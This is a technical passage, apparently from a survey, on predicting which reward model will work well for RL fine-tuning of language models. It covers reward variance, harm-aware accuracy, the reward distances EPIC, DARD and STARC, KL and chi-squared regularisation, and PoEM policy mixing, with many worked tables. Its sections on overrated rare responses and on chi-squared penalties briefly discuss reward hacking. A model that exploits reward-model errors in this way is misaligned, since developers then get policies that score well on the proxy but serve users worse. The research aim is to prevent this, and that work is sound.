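Dividing by the overall standard deviation can also hide the problem when rare responses get extreme scores. Suppose half of a policy's ordinary responses score 0 and half score 0.2, but one response in 1,000 is strange and scores 20. The ordinary scores alone have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the strange responses raise it to 0.64. After division, the gap between the two ordinary scores is 0.31, whereas it would be 2 without the strange responses.

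The normalised variance is 1 in both cases, which looks healthy, but about 97.5% of it comes from responses that the policy almost never produces. More than 99% of groups of eight samples contain only ordinary responses, and training on those groups can use only the much smaller gap. A developer who measures reward variance should therefore also check how much remains after removing the most extreme scores.

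### Accurate but slow

Suppose two reward models, already on a common scale, score three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | Ground truth reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

A orders all three pairs correctly, while B gets one wrong. But A's variance is 0.00005 and B's is 0.144, nearly 3,000 times higher, so the theorem's minimum training time is about 14 times longer with A. B also ranks the best response first, so a policy trained on B moves quickly towards that response.

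Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for tabular policies. One reward model orders every pair correctly, but its scores are so close together that training takes arbitrarily long. Another scores one good response far above the rest and misorders every pair that doesn't include it. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet training is fast as long as the starting policy produces the good response reasonably often. Similar pairs of reward models exist for almost any two accuracy levels, so the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

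The proof described earlier, that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, also relies on low variance. If a reward model gives 1 to a single response and −1 to everything else, and the policy produces that response with probability $p$, the variance is $4p(1-p)$. This is 0.84 when $p=0.3$ and about 0.000004 when $p=0.000001$, so the first policy can learn quickly from this reward model and the second only very slowly.

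### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers to produce a starting policy, then trained five reward models for it. These differed in the share of their training comparisons that were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had written both responses. The other comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model ArmoRM labelled all the comparisons. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserved the order of the responses to every prompt, and therefore perfect accuracy, but removed nearly all the variance in reward on those prompts.

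The study trained the policy with RLOO three times against each reward model. The table gives each reward model's properties and the rank of its gain in ground truth reward after one epoch, which here covered half of the prompts. The ranks follow from the study's Spearman correlations.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
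| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain, compared with −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, was the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy averaged over on-policy and off-policy pairs. Combining the two makes sense because variance affects how fast proxy reward rises, and accuracy affects how much true reward rises with it.

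These figures come from only six reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Much of the contrast between variance and accuracy also comes from the artificial reward model. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the other five in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. That order has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the gain.

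The artificial reward model is also an unusual case of low variance. On half of the prompts, its rewards barely vary between outputs, and on the other half they match the ground truth. Training on it is therefore similar to training on the ground truth reward with half the prompts missing. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of low-variance prompts and the scaling factor had little effect on the trends.

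The training was short, which favours reward models with high variance. In the first couple of epochs, some of the trained reward models produced larger gains than training directly on ArmoRM, which had low variance. Over more epochs, ground truth reward levelled off sooner with the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, and in some cases it may fall. Policies trained with the accurate reward models also reached a given level of ground truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Variance therefore mainly predicts how fast reward rises early in training, and a developer with a large budget should give it less weight.

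Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy in four variations. The table gives the correlations with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch.

| Set-up | Variance (Pearson) | Variance (Spearman) | Combined (Pearson) | Combined (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B, equal variance during training | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
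| Pythia-1B, different ground truth model | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The result for variance alone in the main experiment was by far the strongest of the five. In the third row, Razin and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that every reward model had the same average variance during training, but still ranked the models by the original measure. This made the theorem's bound the same for all six, so any remaining correlation needs another explanation, such as how the variance was distributed over prompts. In the last row, the five trained reward models had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, which left little difference to rank them by.

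### Public reward models

A developer usually chooses among finished reward models that differ in many ways. Razin and colleagues ran training with four public reward models, making one pass over the prompts in each run. Their results show how well each measure would have worked for choosing among the four. The table gives the gain in ground truth reward from training with the best of the four, and with the one each measure ranks first.

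| Starting policy | Best | Highest variance | Highest on-policy accuracy | Highest combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.320 | 0.274 | 0.278 or 0.320 (tie) | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.272 | 0.243 |
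| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

For all six policies, choosing by variance alone would have been worse than choosing at random. Its average selection regret is 22%, compared with 12% for a random choice and about 6% for the combined measure. On-policy accuracy did about as well as the combined measure.

The poor result for variance comes from one reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for every policy. Proxy reward rose fastest with it, but much of that rise didn't carry over to ground truth reward. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, proxy reward rose by 0.870 and ground truth reward by only 0.243. High variance makes a policy learn quickly, including from the reward model's mistakes. A developer can use low variance as a reason to reject a candidate, but shouldn't pick one just because it has the highest variance.

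### Does GRPO remove the effect?

GRPO's rescaling makes small gaps between scores as influential as large ones, so the main example in the Pythia experiment would not hold under GRPO. Multiplying a prompt's scores by 0.001 changes neither their order nor their relative spacing, so the artificial reward model would produce almost exactly the same policy updates as the ground truth reward. With groups of two responses, GRPO uses only which one scores higher, so on-policy accuracy should matter more than variance.

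Some of the problem would remain even with GRPO's rescaling. If all the responses in a group get the same score, GRPO has nothing to rescale. If the scores differ only by noise, GRPO enlarges the noise. Rescaling also can't help a policy learn from a rare response that it doesn't sample.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, so their GRPO runs don't test the artificial one. The best reward model still depended on the starting policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was best for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.131, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a gain of 0.159. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, all four gains fell between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to rank given the variation between runs. Under RLOO, the same policy had clearly done best with RM-Tulu-V2-8B. The reward model with the highest variance was never the best under GRPO either.

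### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance treats all gaps between scores alike, whether they are right or wrong. Shang and colleagues ask instead which of a reward model's errors make a difference to training. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt. If the responses share no features, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

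A response gains ground only if it scores above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often. This leads to five kinds of error:

| Error in the reward model | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to produce the bad response |
| A common bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
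| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign: the policy moves away from it anyway |
| A response that the policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Benign: it hardly affects the updates |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy moves past it |

The third kind does harm if the underrated response is the best one. The fourth is benign only for a limited amount of training. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the response's probability must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare but overrated response can still matter in a long training run.

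The beneficial case is the most surprising. In one simulation, the starting policy produces the best response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and each of three poor ones 15% of the time. The table shows each logit's initial rate of change, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response lowest.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Reward with the error | Rate of change |
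|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each poor one | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, and the best response's probability falls. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. The rewards it receives then hardly vary, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls. With the error, the best response's probability rises from the start.

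Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the best response is rare enough at the start. The result depends on the responses having no features in common. If the best and the mediocre response are similar, learning one also helps the policy learn the other, and a low score for the mediocre response can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. Real answers to the same question often have a lot in common, so underrating mediocre answers may not be safe.

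Shang and colleagues found the same kind of stalling in a real language model. They added two formatting constraints to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints sometimes taught it both, but in about half the runs it learned neither. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work.

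### Harm-aware accuracy

A developer without access to the ground truth can't sort every error into these categories. But Shang and colleagues point out that one group of errors is easy to recognise: wrongly ordered pairs in which the rejected response scores below the policy's average. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count these as mistakes. For $n$ pairs it is

$$\text{HAcc}(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_{r,i})<\max\big\{r(x_i,y_{c,i}),\;\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

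where $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average score of ten responses sampled from the starting policy. Suppose this average is 2. If the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one 1.5, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the rejected one scores 3, both count an error.

This makes the measure depend on the policy with little extra compute. But if a reward model scores a policy's own responses above everything in the test set, its harm-aware accuracy is 100%, however badly it orders the test pairs. The measure is therefore most informative when the test pairs include responses as good as the policy's own.

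Shang and colleagues tested it with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the 13 reward models and four starting policies described earlier. They computed both kinds of accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The correlations and regrets below are calculated from the gains and accuracies they list.

| Starting policy | Spearman, accuracy | Spearman, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware | Regret, random pick |
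|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% | 14% |

Harm-aware accuracy picked the best of the 13 reward models for both Llama policies, which is an improvement. But it picked the same model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, both times, and picked it again for OLMo, where that model was only eleventh best. The correlations never clearly exceed 0.4. For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical because this untuned policy's responses score so low that the adjustment hardly ever applies.

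Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help. When they computed the measures on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations with the gains were negative and the regret was high. A developer who uses harm-aware accuracy should therefore compute it on the prompts planned for RL.

Neither measure predicted the worst outcome in the study. InternLM2-1.8B lowered the ground truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.348 to 0.457. Choosing InternLM2-1.8B for that policy would have given a selection regret of 526%. Its accuracy was 82.8%, sixth of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was 85.0%, tied for eighth. It also made the Qwen policy much worse, although it had done well with a small Qwen policy in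 *Personalized RewardBench*. For OLMo, it was the best of the 13 reward models, with a gain of 0.281.

The damage also varied between runs. On a second set of prompts, InternLM2-1.8B lowered the same Llama policy's reward by an average of 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.924 over three runs. Harm-aware accuracy uses the policy only as it is before training, so it can't detect errors on responses the policy learns to produce later.

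## Distances between reward functions

A developer who has a trusted reward, such as a gold reward model, can compare its scores directly with those of a learned reward. A useful distance between the two has to ignore changes that leave the best policy the same, such as doubling every score. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would count doubling as a difference. It would also give almost no difference between a reward with tiny scores and its exact negative, even though they favour opposite policies.

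### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a distance, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It applies to RL in general, where an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, arrives in state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus based on any function $\Phi$ of the state:

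$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

For example, a robot might earn points for moving towards a goal and lose them for moving away. Over a long run, the discounted points add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they give no policy an advantage.

EPIC has two steps:

1. Remove the shaping by converting each reward to a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

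where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The other terms cancel $\Phi(s')$ and any constant.

2. Sample transitions from a chosen distribution, compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards, and convert it to a distance:

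$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

### Single-turn language tasks

In a single-turn task, the state is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole response $y$, and the episode then ends. No reward follows the response, so the term for $s'$ is zero. The final term is the same for every prompt and response, and the Pearson correlation ignores it. This leaves

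$$C(r)(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

so the first step subtracts each prompt's mean score. The formula makes one adjustment to EPIC, which draws actions without regard to the state. For language, that would mean scoring answers to unrelated questions, so here the responses come from a policy answering the same prompt.

Suppose a trusted reward and two reward models score two responses to each of two prompts. The numbers in brackets are the scores minus the mean score for that prompt.

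| Response | Trusted reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first | 1 (−1) | 20 (−0.5) | 3 (0.5) |
| Prompt 1, second | 3 (1) | 21 (0.5) | 2 (−0.5) |
| Prompt 2, first | 6 (−2) | 2 (−1) | 8 (0.5) |
| Prompt 2, second | 10 (2) | 4 (1) | 7 (−0.5) |

The correlation with the trusted reward on the raw scores is −0.84 for A and 0.78 for B, which gives distances of 0.96 and 0.33. B looks much closer, although it puts both pairs in the wrong order. After the subtraction, A's correlation is 1 and its distance is 0, while B's correlation is −0.95 and its distance is 0.99.

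This subtraction suits RL but not the selection of training data across prompts, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it led to worse choices.

EPIC's distance doesn't always add information to ranking accuracy. If a reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, as in Wen and colleagues' simple model, each accuracy corresponds to exactly one distance. An accuracy of 75% gives a distance of 0.38, and 90% gives 0.16. The distance does add information when the sizes of the errors matter. Razin and colleagues made an artificial reward model that had perfect accuracy but whose scores were shrunk to a thousandth on half the prompts. Its distance would be about 0.38 if the true scores varied equally on all prompts. Shrinking the scores to a thousandth on every prompt would give a distance of 0, even if the policy then learned very slowly.

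### Testing EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated task in which an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways, trained policies on each one, and measured the policies' returns under the true reward. They also wrote a misleading reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward except at one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table lists each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both.

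| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

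Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. For the four learned rewards, smaller distances went with better policies, whichever transitions Gleave and colleagues used. Distance also tracked policy performance across checkpoints of the same reward model. But Mirage looked almost perfect on transitions from the random and expert policies, because those policies rarely or never visited the distant spot. Only the mixture visited it often enough to reveal the problem.

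Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which here (unlike selection regret) means the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. The regret is at most

$$16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward. The constant $K$ measures how much more often an optimised policy makes any given transition than it appears in the test data. If a policy always gives a response that makes up one in 10,000 of the test responses, $K$ is at least 10,000. The limit is then too loose to be useful unless the distance is extremely small.

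### DARD and STARC

Because EPIC combines states at random, it may evaluate a learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to generate more realistic transitions. On a simulated robot arm, EPIC gave a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned from reward labels, but the policies trained on them had returns of 33 and 82 respectively. DARD gave distances of 0.064 and 0.050, which matched the order of the returns. DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because noise in the reward model can then dominate the comparison.

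Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances. Each puts the rewards in a standard form, divides them by their size, and measures how far apart they are. The standard form also removes differences in how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. In single-turn tasks, this extra step changes nothing, because the response fully determines the outcome. One simple version of STARC then subtracts the average score of a fixed policy's responses to each prompt. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a common final step:

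$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac12\,\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the rewards in standard form, scaled to length 1. If each response counts in proportion to its probability under the policy, $d$ equals the Pearson distance in EPIC.

STARC's main addition is a stronger guarantee. Let $J_1$ be a policy's average true return, and suppose the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can lose at most

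$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. This covers every such pair of policies, not just optimal ones, and expresses the loss as a share of the range from the worst policy to the best. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same range and distance. A large distance therefore means that optimisation could do real harm, though not that a particular training run will. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form, and can even give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

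In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments (32 states and four actions), the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC.

In language tasks, $U$ can be very large. Suppose a prompt has $n$ possible responses, half worth 1 and half worth 0. A reward model scores every response correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 2. If all responses are weighted equally, the distance is about $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.002 for a million responses. But a policy that fully optimises this reward always gives the misscored response, so its true reward is 0 when it could have been 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, so the distance would be far too small to measure.

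### Why a small average error isn't enough

The same problem affects any average over data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to a bad policy. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from the data on which the developer measured the error.

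A reward model can greatly overrate a response that the data rarely include and still have a low average error. If a response has probability $p$ in the data, an error of size $e$ on it adds only $pe$ to the average error. An average error of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows an error as large as $\varepsilon/p$ on that response.

Consider a reward model that is right about two responses and wrong about a third, very rare one:

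| Response | Probability in the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.7999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strange | 0.0001 | 0 | 3 |

The average error is 0.0003 and the EPIC distance is only 0.075, but a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the strange response every time and earns a true reward of 0. The starting policy, which gives each response with the same probability as in the data, earns 0.6.

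### What KL regularisation repairs

A KL penalty makes such a collapse less likely, because the penalty grows when the policy makes a rare response common. The next table shows the ideal policy for this example under four penalty strengths, first with the flawed reward model and then with a perfect one.

| $\beta$ | Share of strange responses | True reward, flawed model | True reward, perfect model |
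|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.645 | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.695 | 0.702 |
| 0.25 | 49% | 0.419 | 0.824 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.987 |

A strong penalty makes the flawed reward model almost harmless, but it also prevents most of the improvement a perfect reward model could bring. With a weak penalty, the policy collapses as before. A real training run might avoid the collapse because it never samples the strange response, but a developer can't rely on that.

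Making a response rarer gives surprisingly little protection against an overestimate of its score. If the other responses have similar scores, a response with reference probability $p$ makes up more than half of the ideal policy's output once its score exceeds theirs by about $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta=0.1$, that is 0.92 points for $p=0.0001$ and 1.38 points for a response a hundred times rarer. The required overestimate grows slowly as $p$ falls, while the response's effect on average error shrinks almost in proportion to $p$. Fluri and colleagues show that regularised training, including the kind used with language models, therefore has the same basic problem.

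How often extreme errors occur also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that weakening the KL penalty can keep improving the policy if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors.

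Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising a different measure of change, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigg[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\bigg]$$

For a single prompt, let $\rho$ be the correlation between learned and true reward under the starting policy. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations,

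$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The square root limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the part of the learned reward that is unrelated to the true reward. A policy that always gives the strange response has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. Its proxy gain is 11.9 standard deviations. According to the formula, true reward could fall by 3.0, which matches the actual fall. In four realistic settings, including language model training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties did. But the formula also depends on how far the trained policy will move, so we can't predict the result from the distance alone.

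### Uses with language models

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC as ways to evaluate rewards, but actual uses on language tasks seem to be rare. In one example, *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues used RL to make language models less toxic, with a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the models' outputs before and after training. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally. Its rewards were closer to the true one, as measured by STARC, than those from standard methods, and new policies trained on them were also less toxic. This agreement between STARC and the RL results is encouraging, but the study compares methods of recovering one reward and doesn't rank a varied set of reward models.

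Researchers have also applied EPIC to reward models that judge images. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used it for rewards based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured EPIC on 2,000 observations, half from a random policy and half from one trained on the true reward. This mixture resembles the one that exposed Mirage.

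No published work seems to test how well these distances rank language reward models by downstream RL value. Experiments with a gold reward model could easily add such a test. Razin and colleagues already had every candidate's scores for 5,000 responses, so they would have needed only the gold scores for the same responses to compute the distances. Outside such experiments, developers often have no trusted reward to compare with.

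### Ranking policies automatically

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, avoid the need for a trusted reward. Their measure, PPAC (policy preference alignment coefficient), takes pairs of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, with a label for the better one in each pair. It assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert policy that is optimal under the unknown true reward, and the rejected ones from a single weaker policy. The calculation has four steps:

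1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Repeatedly shift this policy towards actions with higher estimated value, saving a series of policies along the way. If the estimates and updates are exact, each policy is provably better than the one before.
4. Run the saved policies from the same starting states, rank them by their total reward under the candidate reward model, and compute the Spearman correlation with their known order. PPAC is the average correlation over the starting states.

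The developer generates the series once and can reuse it for every candidate. Wang and colleagues tested five hand-made rewards on a grid navigation task and a simulated running robot. The first two should score equally, and the next two add a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal. The last is constant in the grid task and random in the robot task.

| Reward | PPAC, grid | PPAC, robot |
|---|---|---|
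| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small distracting bonus | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large distracting bonus | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC put the rewards in the expected order on both tasks. A measure based on pairwise preferences gave each of the first four rewards a perfect score. On the robot task, STARC, estimated from samples, placed the shaped reward further from the true reward than the one with a small bonus, although the shaped reward's distance should in theory be zero.

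Wang and colleagues based the expected order on how they built the rewards. They don't report training policies on all five, so the results don't show that PPAC predicts downstream RL value. Its assumptions are also doubtful for language models, because the preferred response in a pair is often the better of two imperfect answers. A developer could replace the generated series with existing models of known quality, but in Frick and colleagues' test, how well a reward model ranked whole models was almost unrelated to how useful it was in training.

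## Predicting the trained policy from policies already trained

If developers could predict the policy that a reward model would produce, they could simply grade that policy. The ideal result of RL with a KL penalty follows the formula from the comparison with best-of-N sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues use this formula in PoEM (product of experts mixing, September 2026), which approximates the outcome of RL on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards.

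### The closed-form optimum

Of all possible policies, the one with the highest average reward after the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the average reward minus the penalty on prompt $x$ equals

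$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

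Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt and $\beta=1$. A developer has already trained one policy on reward $r_1$ and another on $r_2$, and now wants to know the effect of training on a new reward, the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

| Response | Reference probability | $r_1$ | Policy for $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Policy for $r_2$ | New reward | Policy for new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
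| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 |

For the new reward, multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{0.5}$, $e^{1.5}$ and $e^{1}$ gives 0.82, 1.34 and 0.54. Dividing these by their sum, 2.71, gives the last column. B's probability rises, A's falls, and C's barely changes. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.5$, B's probability would rise to 68%.

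*Drift* (2025) points out that a developer can't compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Sampling from the reference policy and weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ works only while the ideal policy stays close to the reference, since responses that are rare under the reference are as hard to sample this way as with best-of-N.

### Combining trained policies

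Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, relies on this link between policies and rewards. The logarithm of the ratio, or log-ratio, measures how much more likely training has made a response. For policy $k$ it is

$$\phi_k(x,y)=\log\pi_k(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

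In the example, the log-ratios of the policy for $r_1$ are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus a constant, so the policy preserves the differences between the rewards.

If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r=\sum_k\alpha_k r_k$, and every old policy is ideal for its own reward with the same $\beta$, then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,\phi_k(x,y)\Big)$$

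With weights of one half each, this means multiplying the two policies' probabilities and taking the square root. The results are 0.25, 0.41 and 0.17, which rescale to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, matching the last column of the table.

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already used this rule with weights chosen by the user. They combined Llama-2-7B policies trained with PPO and compared the combinations with policies retrained on the weighted rewards. The combinations generally earned more reward than the retrained policies on summarisation and less when balancing harmlessness against humour. If a combination is used to predict the retrained policy, a difference in either direction is an error.

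### How PoEM works

A developer with a new reward model usually doesn't know how it relates to older ones, so PoEM estimates the weights. It has five steps:

1. Collect policies trained from the same reference policy on different rewards.
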